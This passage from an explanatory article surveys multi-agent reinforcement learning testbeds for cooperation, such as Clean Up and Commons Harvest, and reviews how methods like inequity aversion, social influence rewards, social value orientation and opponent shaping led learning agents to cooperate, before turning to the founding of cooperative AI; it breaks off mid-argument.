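# Deep multi-agent reinforcement learning testbeds for cooperation and their displacement by language models

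## What a cooperation testbed is: games, agents and dilemmas

A cooperation testbed is a simulated world in which researchers place several artificial agents with partly conflicting interests and observe whether they come to cooperate. The best-known ones resemble simple video games viewed from above. Figures move over a grid, collect apples for points, and can help or obstruct one another. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numerical weights, controls each figure and at first acts mostly at random. The usual training method is multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn at once by trial and error, each adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward.

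DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, published a series of such games from 2017 and later gathered many of them into a suite called Melting Pot. Between 2020 and 2023 the games were the main testbed for cooperative AI, the study of how machines and people can achieve joint gains. Much of that work has since moved to agents built on language models. The games draw on older theory about social dilemmas, in which each individual gains by defecting but all do worse if everyone defects.

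### Dilemmas with a single choice

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

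Game theorists label the four payoffs R (the reward for mutual cooperation), P (the punishment for mutual defection), T (the temptation to exploit a cooperator) and S (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector). A two-player game is a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when players have at least one of two motives to defect. The condition 2R > T + S rules out games in which players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. The first motive is greed (T > R), which means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with one. The second is fear (P > S), which means that defecting is better than cooperating when the other player defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives. Chicken has only greed, since a player who faces a defector does better to cooperate. Stag Hunt has only fear, since a player has reason to defect only if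 the other player might defect.

With more than two players, dilemmas come in two main forms. One is the public good, which some players must contribute to and everyone benefits from. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. Each token in the pot returns only half a token to the player who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 20 tokens, and if nobody gives, each keeps 10. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends with 25.

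A common-pool resource is shared and can be used up. Fisheries and groundwater are the standard cases. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, describe such a resource as a stock (the fish in the sea) and a flow (the yearly catch that the stock can support). Whoever takes a fish keeps all of it, while the damage to the stock falls on everyone equally, so self-interested users keep taking fish past the point where the stock can recover. Users cooperate by limiting what they take, whereas cooperating to provide a public good means taking an action that lowers one's own payoff.

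### Markov games

Real dilemmas usually involve more than one choice. Leibo and colleagues point out that people cooperate over time and by degrees, with partial knowledge of what others are doing and some chance to react to it. They therefore proposed the sequential social dilemma, in which cooperating is a course of behaviour that agents learn, carried out through many small actions in a simulated world.

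The mathematical frame is the partially observed Markov game. For N players, in the notation of Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, it has these parts:

- A set of states $S$. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the position of every player and every apple.
- An observation function $O(s,i)$, which gives player $i$'s limited view of state $s$.
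- A set of actions $A^i$ for each player, such as stepping, turning or firing a beam.
- A transition function $T$, which takes the current state and everyone's actions and gives the probability of each possible next state.
- A reward function $r^i$ for each player, which gives that player's points for the current state and joint action.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. Each player has its own reward, and these rewards need not add up to zero, as they do in chess, or be identical, as they are in a team sport, so the players can face a dilemma.

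A policy $\pi^i(a \mid o)$ is a player's rule of behaviour: for each observation $o$, the probability of taking each action $a$. Each player's goal is a policy that maximises its expected discounted return,

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i(s_t, a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The 2017 experiments used 0.99 by default, in episodes of 1,000 steps. An apple 100 steps away then counts for about 37 per cent of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent, which matters a good deal in games where the cost of greed arrives late. The prisoner's dilemma is the special case of a Markov game with one state that both players see in full.

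### How agents learn, and from whom

The 2017 agents used Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate $Q(o,a)$ of the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ on observation $o$. After each step it compares that estimate with what happened, namely the reward $r$ it received plus its best estimate for the new observation $o'$, and moves the old figure part of the way towards the new one:

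$$Q(o,a) \leftarrow Q(o,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks one at random to keep exploring. In the runs of Leibo and colleagues, the share of random actions fell from 100 to 10 per cent during training. Hughes and colleagues instead used an actor-critic method, in which the network outputs action probabilities directly and training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than a second estimate predicted. Neither method has a built-in notion of cooperation, so if agents learn to cooperate, it is because cooperating led to reward.

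For one agent in a fixed world with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning provably converges on the best policy under suitable conditions. This guarantee fails when several agents learn at once. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains that whenever one agent improves its policy, the world changes for all the others, a problem called non-stationarity. An agent may learn that harvesting all day is rewarding because two others happen to be keeping the water clean. When those two stop, its estimates are wrong. Independent learners cannot anticipate this because they treat one another as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues accepted the instability as "a feature, not a bug", since they wanted to describe what happens when self-interested learners share a world, but it is a handicap for anyone who wants to build agents that perform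 well.

Most of this training is self-play, in which agents meet only one another or copies of themselves. Self-play supplies endless partners without extra work, but agents can overfit to one another, learning habits that work with their training partners and fail with anyone else. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that researchers can mistake this for progress, so their suite tests agents with co-players they never met in training.

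In a language-model agent, a pretrained language model chooses actions from a text description of the situation. The agent starts with knowledge of human behaviour and a description of the game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives it the basic rules in a prompt and describes its surroundings in text. A reinforcement learner starts without this knowledge or a description of the game, so it has to discover by chance even that apples are worth points.

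### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

Since no single step in a Markov game counts as cooperating, the formal definition starts from policies. It takes two sets of them with no members in common, one that counts as cooperation and one that counts as defection. Let $C(k)$ be the average payoff to a cooperator when $k$ of the other $N-1$ players cooperate, and $D(k)$ the average payoff to a defector in the same company. The game is a sequential social dilemma, on the definition of Hughes and colleagues, if three conditions hold:

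1. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
2. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
3. There is fear, greed or both. Fear means $D(k) > C(k)$ when few others cooperate; greed means $D(k) > C(k)$ when many do.

(The original writes $R_c$ and $R_d$, and its index sometimes counts the player itself and sometimes only the others. Counting only the others throughout avoids the muddle.)

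A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots a player's payoff from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. The following numbers, for a five-player game, are invented.

| Others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Payoff from defecting | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

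The lines for cooperating and defecting both rise from left to right, because everyone benefits when others cooperate. Full cooperation gives each player 9, which beats the 2 of mutual defection and the 1 of a lone cooperator, so the first two conditions hold. At the left edge, where nobody else cooperates, a player gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, which creates fear. Greed appears at the right edge, where everyone else cooperates and a defector gets 12 instead of 9. Because the defection line is higher throughout, a player gains by defecting whatever the rest do, and five such players end with 2 each. Raising the left end of the cooperation line above 2 would remove the fear and leave a game like Chicken. Lowering the right end of the defection line below 9 instead would remove the greed and leave a game that resembles Stag Hunt.

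The diagram also shows what Du and colleagues call the minimum viable coalition, the smallest number of players who can cooperate and each do better than if everyone defected. In the invented game this number is two, because a cooperator with one fellow cooperator gets 3. The larger the number, the more players have to change their behaviour together before any of them benefits.

Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal if defection is the best policy over any sufficiently short period. Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the two games that appear most often in later research, are both intertemporal.

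### Clean Up

Clean Up is a grid-world public-goods game. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect in an orchard, and apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. The Melting Pot version has seven players. Each sees a window of 11 by 11 grid cells, which extends nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side. The network receives this view as an image of 88 by 88 pixels. A player can step in four directions, turn left or right, fire a cleaning beam and zap other players. The cleaning beam has a short range, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean the river and earns nothing while away.

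Pollution builds up at a steady rate. In the 2018 version, for five players, new waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point no apples grow at all. The episode opens with the river in that state, and nobody scores until somebody has cleaned. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a faster reimplementation of these games, use a rule that amounts to

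$$P(\text{apple}) = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\theta_d - f}{\theta_d - \theta_r},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where $f$ is the polluted fraction of the river and "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. Growth runs at its maximum rate $\alpha$ while pollution stays at or below $\theta_r$, then falls in a straight line to zero at $\theta_d$. If $\theta_r$ were 0 and $\theta_d$ were 40 per cent, a river one-fifth polluted would yield apples at half the full rate.

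Free-riding in this game means staying in the orchard and eating while others clean. Agents learn it easily because apples give an immediate reward, while pollution builds up slowly elsewhere, often out of view. If everyone free-rides, the river clogs and all scores fall to zero. According to Agapiou and colleagues, two simultaneous cleaners are enough for the best apple growth rate in their version, so players must decide whose turn it is to clean as well as whether to contribute.

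Players can also punish each other. In Melting Pot, a zap removes its target from the game for 50 steps. The 2018 version instead has a fine, which takes 1 point from the player who uses it and 50 from the target.

### Commons Harvest

Commons Harvest is a grid-world common-pool game. Apples are again worth 1 point each, but no work is needed to make them grow. They regrow only where other apples remain nearby, and the chance of regrowth on each step depends on how many there are within a radius of two cells. The published versions differ in their numbers:

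| Apples nearby | Hughes and colleagues | Average wait | SocialJax | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.025 | 40 steps |

The waits are calculated from the probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples stay in place. An episode in the 2018 version lasts 1,000 steps, so under the *SocialJax* numbers a patch with one apple left would barely regrow in that time. Once a player eats the last apple, the patch stays bare until the game resets.

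Over-harvesting looks like competent play because the agent goes to the nearest apple, eats it, clears the patch and moves on. A sustainable harvester takes apples from the dense parts, leaves a few in every patch and spares those that connect one patch to another. But any other player can then take the apples it leaves. A lone agent does not face this problem, and Perolat and colleagues found that one learned to harvest sustainably when it had a small map to itself. Their original version of the game also had a beam that removes another player for 25 steps and affects either player's score only through the apples they miss.

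Melting Pot has several maps for this game. In the open map, every player can reach every patch of apples. In the closed map, the apples grow in two rooms, each with a single entrance that one player can guard. In a third map, each room has two entrances, so a player needs a partner to guard it.

### Measuring the dilemma

Researchers can't work out the cooperating and defecting policies of games like these by hand, so they train examples of each and let them play together. For Commons Harvest, Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. For Clean Up, they produced free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting payoff curves met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

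Guo and colleagues instead trained their cooperators on a reward common to all players and their defectors on individual reward, then averaged the results over 30 episodes. In Clean Up they found greed, since an agent gets a higher return by stopping once enough others clean. Apples grew only with at least three cooperators, a stricter requirement than the Melting Pot description suggests. Differences like this are a reason for care when comparing scores across versions of a game. In Commons Harvest they found fear. An agent does best to hold back when all its co-players do, but on the open map a single defector severely cut the returns of all the others by eating the last apple in patch after patch.

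These curves depend on which policies count as cooperation and which as defection. Leibo and colleagues had already conceded that cooperativeness in such games is a matter of degree, and that researchers have to classify policies by choosing cut-off values on some measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent fires its beam.

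## 2017 to 2020: what made selfish learners cooperate

In the first experiments with these games, researchers put ordinary self-interested learners into a dilemma, changed one feature of the environment at a time and recorded what the agents learned to do. The researchers were not trying to make the agents cooperate.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues built two games for pairs of learners in 2017. In Gathering, both players collect apples worth 1 point each, and a picked apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set time. A hit doesn't directly change either player's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The team varied how quickly apples reappeared and how long a removed player stayed out, trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and counted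 how often they fired.

Agents became aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired their beams much less where apples were plentiful. The differences appeared early in training, and when beam use changed later, it almost always rose. The team then matched peaceful policies from the rich settings against aggressive ones from the poor settings and tabulated the scores. Most of the settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent never gets against an aggressive one.

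In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and a joint capture brings a larger reward than a lone one. A wider radius or a larger team bonus led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by what is hard to learn in each game. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting in a pair takes more skill than hunting alone, so the extra capacity helped agents defect in Gathering and cooperate in Wolfpack. The comparison covers only two network sizes, but it shows that how much agents cooperate in games like these depends partly on how difficult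 cooperation is to carry out. A payoff table leaves out this difficulty, since both games can yield the table of a prisoner's dilemma.

### Collapse and recovery on the commons

Perolat and colleagues followed a group of independent learners through thousands of episodes of the original Commons Harvest. They could learn little about the state of the group from individual scores, so they tracked four other quantities: total reward, equality, sustainability (the average time in the episode at which apples were eaten), and peace (how much of the time players were not sidelined by the removal beam).

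Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, ate the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam. Apples stayed plentiful, and total reward was close to its eventual peak. Then the agents became good at harvesting, and the apple stock collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random, and no more apples could grow after about 500 steps of an episode. Total reward began to recover around episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

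The recovery came from agents removing rivals with the beam, not from restraint. They had learned that this left more apples for themselves, first when apples were very scarce and later in richer conditions too. With some agents out of the game at any moment, the rest could eat freely without exhausting the stock. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behaviour. Late in training, an agent did better by using the beam however many others used it, although the group would have earned most with seven players not using it.

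In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire a beam. It kept the others out of a small territory and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. On maps with walled regions, where every agent had a beam, rewards were more unequal when it was easier to keep others out. The first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of the reward for a long time, and on a map where one region was richer than the others, the other agents never caught up. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons. Their evidence supports this as far as the supply of apples is concerned, but the agents sustained that supply through conflict and exclusion.

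### The baseline failure

Later experiments used unmodified agents, which typically failed to cooperate, as the standard baseline. In 2018, the ordinary actor-critic agents of Hughes and colleagues failed to reach good group outcomes in either Clean Up or Commons Harvest. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) reported the same result for agents whose learning settings were continually tuned by an automatic search. Their groups ended at zero in Clean Up and at about 400 apples in Commons Harvest, which is what a group gets when everyone picks as fast as possible. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a common finding that unmodified self-interested agents trained from scratch do not learn to cooperate in social dilemmas.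 The exceptions are settings where agents gain little from defecting, such as the apple-rich versions of Gathering.

In 2018 Hughes and colleagues attributed selfish learners' failure to cooperate in these games to the need for several agents to change their behavior together and the long delay before defection has bad consequences.

The simplest remedy is prosocial training, which rewards each agent for the group's average return. Most of these researchers avoided it. An agent that receives points for apples that others pick gets a poor signal about its own actions and may learn to do nothing, which the field calls the lazy agent problem. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, add that selfish newcomers can free-ride on such a group, and that in real situations agents often cannot see one another's rewards. Hughes and colleagues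 also objected that a shared reward assumes away what they wanted to explain, which was how individuals with separate interests come to cooperate. They and others therefore changed something inside each agent.

### Inequity aversion

The change that Hughes and colleagues tried in 2018 came from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who had modelled people as disliking unequal outcomes. In place of its own points $r_i^t$, agent $i$ learns from

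$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

where $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$ is a running total of player $j$'s rewards in which older rewards fade at a rate set by $\gamma\lambda$. Players eat their apples at different moments, so comparing single steps would mean little. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for being behind, and Hughes and colleagues loosely call it envy. The $\beta$ term penalises it for being ahead, which they call guilt. Their strongest results came at $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. In a group of five, an agent 8 points ahead of everyone else then loses 0.4 points per step, and an agent 8 points behind everyone else loses 40.

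Guilt led agents to cooperate in Clean Up. An agent that has eaten more than the others can narrow the gap by cleaning, because clean water grows apples for them to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy did not help in Clean Up, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined players who pulled ahead, which punished over-eating as it happened, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to fines.

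When the team delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. This is good evidence that the added term works by immediately penalising an agent for behaviour whose harm comes much later. However, selfish players could exploit guilty agents, and cooperation in Clean Up required a group made up largely of guilty agents.

### Social influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that did not depend on seeing other agents' points. Their agents receive a bonus for changing what others do. The bonus for agent $k$ is

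$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\Big]$$

and the agent learns from a weighted sum of this bonus and its apples. The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s next action given what $k$ actually did. The second averages over the other things $k$ might have done. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first departs from the second and is zero when they are the same. If $j$ would step left or right with equal probability on average, but steps left with probability 0.9 after what $k$ did, $k$ earns about 0.37.

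In the first of three experiments, some agents received the bonus and others only reacted to them, and the program that computed the bonus had access to the other agents' policies. Total reward rose in both Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In one recorded game of Clean Up, the influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that there were apples outside the neighbour's own view. The second experiment gave agents a channel for sending symbols and used the bonus to train the messages. The agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Clean Up and 0.34 in Commons Harvest. In the third, each agent learned a model of what the others would do and computed its bonus from that, without access to their policies. Jaques and colleagues report higher total rewards than inequity aversion had reached.

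The formula rewards helpful and harmful influence alike. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that whether the bonus leads to cooperation may depend on the game and on how the weights are set. The message channel is safer in this respect, because a listener rewarded only for the apples it collects can learn to ignore messages that do not help it.

### Imitating niceness

Reciprocity is the oldest explanation of cooperation between selfish players. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma its classic form is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. A grid world has no single move to copy. Eccles and colleagues got round this by having agents copy how much good another player does. Their groups contain one innovator, which learns from its own points alone, and one or more imitators, each with an added reward of

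$$r_{\text{int}}(t) = -\big(N(T_{\text{im}}) - N(T_{\text{inv}})\big)^2$$

where $N(T)$ is the niceness of everything a player has done so far in the episode. In the learned version, the niceness of one action is $n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Here $V$ estimates the imitator's future reward given the innovator's situation, and $Q$ estimates it given the innovator's action as well, so the difference is what that action does for the imitator. $N(T)$ adds these up, with older actions counting for less. The imitator loses reward whenever it is nicer or nastier than the innovator.

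Eccles and colleagues checked the niceness measure in Coins, a two-player game in which each player has a colour, gets 1 point for picking up any coin, and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that colour. The network correctly rated taking the other player's colour lowest, with an average niceness of −0.35, and rated everything else close to zero. In Clean Up with four imitators, the selfish innovator periodically went to the river first and the imitators joined in cleaning. In Commons Harvest, the group collapsed as usual and then recovered.

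Two further tests show that the cooperation depended on the imitators' reciprocity. Agents trained to resemble the innovator's general behaviour, without matching its niceness within the episode, did no better than selfish ones. And when the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean and let several copies of it keep learning together without imitators, cleaning declined quickly, because the innovator had cooperated only while doing so increased its own reward. In Coins the imitators did worse than an earlier tit-for-tat agent by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, which switched between a ready-made cooperative policy and a ready-made defecting one. Eccles and colleagues suspect that the abrupt switching is easier for the other player to learn from.

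### Social value orientation

The last of these additions to the reward lets agents differ in how much they care about others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed it from psychology, where social value orientation means a person's preferred division of resources between self and others. They express a division as a reward angle,

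$$\theta(\vec R) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}}_i - \theta(\vec R)\big|$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players and $w$ sets how much the preference matters. If only the agent itself earns anything, the angle is 0°. If it earns as much as the others do on average, the angle is 45°, and if only the others earn, it is 90°. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}_i$ and pays for any distance from it.

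McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Clean Up or a variant of Commons Harvest with separate patches. The table gives average group returns, with equality scores in brackets, where 1 means equal shares and 0 means one agent takes everything.

| Target angles | Commons Harvest variant | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
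| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations of only altruists earned a lot but shared it unequally. Most of them served the group while a few specialised in eating, since the others' work benefited the group only if someone ate the apples. Mixed populations with a high average target angle earned a lot and shared it more equally. In these populations, agents with larger target angles cleaned more, left more of the last apples in a patch uneaten, and went to the river while apples were still in view.

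McKee and colleagues credit the diversity of the mixed populations, where the typical agent did earn more than the typical agent in a uniform population. But the best mixed populations had an average angle of 75°, meaning a strong concern for others, and there was no uniform population at 75° for comparison. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with higher typical returns only in the Commons Harvest variant, and only where the average angle was high. A strong average concern for others accounts for much of the result, and the separate effect of diversity is less certain. Other researchers later repeated the comparison on much faster versions of the games.

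### Opponent shaping

All the remedies so far change an agent's reward. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) changes the learning rule instead. Its method, LOLA, is the origin of opponent shaping, in which an agent learns by taking into account how its actions change what the other agents learn.

Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the adjustable numbers that define two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and moves its own numbers uphill:

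$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

A LOLA learner assumes that player 2 is about to take a naive step of its own, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, and maximises $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$, its return after that step. For small steps this is roughly $V^1 + (\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$, and ignoring the way $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ itself depends on $\theta^1$, gives the LOLA update:

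$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The new term has two factors. $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures what player 1 would gain from each change in player 2's policy. $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns. Together they push player 1 towards policies that lead player 2 to learn behaviour that benefits player 1.

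The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why this leads to reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues use payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

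If a naive learner's partner starts out playing more or less at random, the partner's moves hardly depend on what the learner does. The learner therefore loses a point each time it cooperates and gets nothing in return, so it learns to defect, as does the partner.

Suppose that player 1 cooperates with probability $p$ after player 2 has cooperated and $q$ after player 2 has defected. By cooperating, player 2 gives up 1 point now and gains $2(p-q)$ in the next round, or $1.92(p-q)$ after discounting at the 0.96 used in the experiment. If $p-q$ is above roughly 0.52, player 2 gains more than it loses by cooperating, and even a naive learner in its position will move towards cooperation. A naive player 1 has no reason to widen the gap between $p$ and $q$, because it treats player 2's behaviour as fixed. LOLA's extra term gives it one, because a wider gap turns player 2's learning towards cooperation,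 which is worth 2 points a round to player 1. When both players learn this way, each makes its cooperation depend on the other's, which is tit-for-tat.

Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, which is close to permanent defection. Foerster and colleagues reported an 81.0 per cent probability of tit-for-tat play for LOLA and 20.8 per cent for naive learning. They also tested whether an agent benefits from switching from naive learning to LOLA. The switch raised its score from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate learner that anticipated LOLA's own update scored lower against a LOLA agent than plain LOLA did.

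LOLA was less reliable in Coins, where agents have to estimate gradients from play. LOLA agents that could read the other player's network weights took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, while naive agents took coins regardless of colour. The figure fell to about 60 per cent when LOLA agents had to infer the other player's policy from its behaviour.

LOLA's rule is also inconsistent, since each agent assumes that the other is naive even when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in turn, and proposes a rule meant to be consistent when both players use it. *LOQA* (2024) lists other successors, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule. Researchers have since tried opponent shaping on language models.

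### The objection that cooperation was built in

Guilty agents clean the river because their designers penalized them for being ahead of other agents. Like selfish agents, they follow reward, but their reward includes this penalty. Their success shows that a particular preference, once enough agents have it, leads to cooperation in a particular game, not that self-interested learners discover cooperation. Researchers made similar criticisms of one another's work. Foerster and colleagues complained that earlier reciprocal agents had reciprocity coded in by hand, Jaques and colleagues objected to hand-made social rewards, and Wang and colleagues counted Foerster's own method, LOLA, among the hand-crafted approaches.

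The objection is strongest against altruists with a target angle of 90°, whose reward is close to an instruction to serve others. It is weaker against niceness imitation, where only the imitators have reciprocity built in and the innovator learns to clean purely because doing so raises its own return. LOLA agents optimize only their own return, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) treats them as evidence that self-interested agents can reach the socially best outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the right learning rule. Someone still had to design that rule, however, and its strongest form requires access to the other player's weights.

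Building a preference into the agents did not guarantee cooperation either. Agents that wanted an equal split earned almost nothing in Clean Up, perhaps because five players who all earn nothing are already equal. A reward term for envy led to cooperation in one game but did not help in the other, which would be hard to explain if the designers had simply written cooperation into the agents.

Hughes and colleagues defended the method in 2025 by arguing that each added term is an interpretable hypothesis about what supports cooperation, which an experimenter can switch on and off. The 2018 team had made a small check of that kind against laboratory findings on people. In simple two-player games, selfish agents never used a button that gave apples away, while guilty agents used it even when it left them worse off. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although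 they gained nothing by it. People in laboratory experiments do give money to strangers, but Fehr and Schmidt had designed their model to account for such behaviour, so the agreement is weak support. A stronger test would compare the agents with people playing Clean Up itself, but according to Hughes and colleagues, nobody had reported one before 2025.

Wang and colleagues took the objection more directly and asked when such preferences would arise without a designer choosing them. Each of their agents learns from

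$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^{\top}\sigma\big(\mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

where $r_i^E$ is the agent's own points and $\mathbf{f}_i$ lists every player's recent rewards. The second part is a very small neural network, the reward network, which turns those rewards into a feeling about them, good or bad ($\sigma$ sets negative values to zero). Within its lifetime an agent learns by ordinary reinforcement learning with this network held fixed. Over a longer timescale, a process modelled on natural selection copies the more successful networks and mutates them.

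Evolution produced no improvement in Clean Up and a moderate one in Commons Harvest when each agent had its own reward network, networks were selected for raising their owner's score, and agents were matched at random. Cooperation appeared under two other arrangements. In one, the program matched cooperative agents with each other, though this worked only if the agents also had reward networks. In the other, all five players in an episode shared one reward network, which was selected for the group's total return. Agents in this second arrangement were matched at random and did about as well as agents with hand-tuned inequity aversion. The evolved networks differed between the games. Rewarding agents for other players' rewards was enough in Clean Up, while Commons Harvest seemed to need something more complex.

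This agrees with evolutionary theory, which predicts that altruism will not spread when selection acts on individuals who mix at random. The method still relies on a designer, because Wang and colleagues chose to select on group return, which reintroduces the group's interest at a slower timescale. They also let every agent see the others' rewards exactly, and they suggest studying noisy or deceptive signals next.

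## 2020 to 2021: why cooperative AI took these games as its laboratory

Researchers first used Clean Up and Commons Harvest to study how self-interested learners behave. At the end of 2020, several of these researchers helped found a field with wider aims, called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out its agenda. Allan Dafoe worked on AI governance at Oxford. His seven co-authors were at DeepMind, and three of them, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kevin McKee, had run many of the grid-world experiments. In May 2021, Dafoe and five others made the case for the field to a wider audience in a comment in *Nature*.

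The new field of cooperative AI deals with problems among several parties whose interests all count, and it takes those interests as given. Dafoe and colleagues call these problems horizontal. They call AI alignment, which tries to get a machine to do what the person in charge of it wants, a vertical problem because that person's wishes take priority. Two driving systems that perfectly obey their own passengers could still block each other at a junction.

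Dafoe and colleagues did not set out a step-by-step argument for training agents in simulated games. Such an argument needs four premises, and they state some more openly than others:

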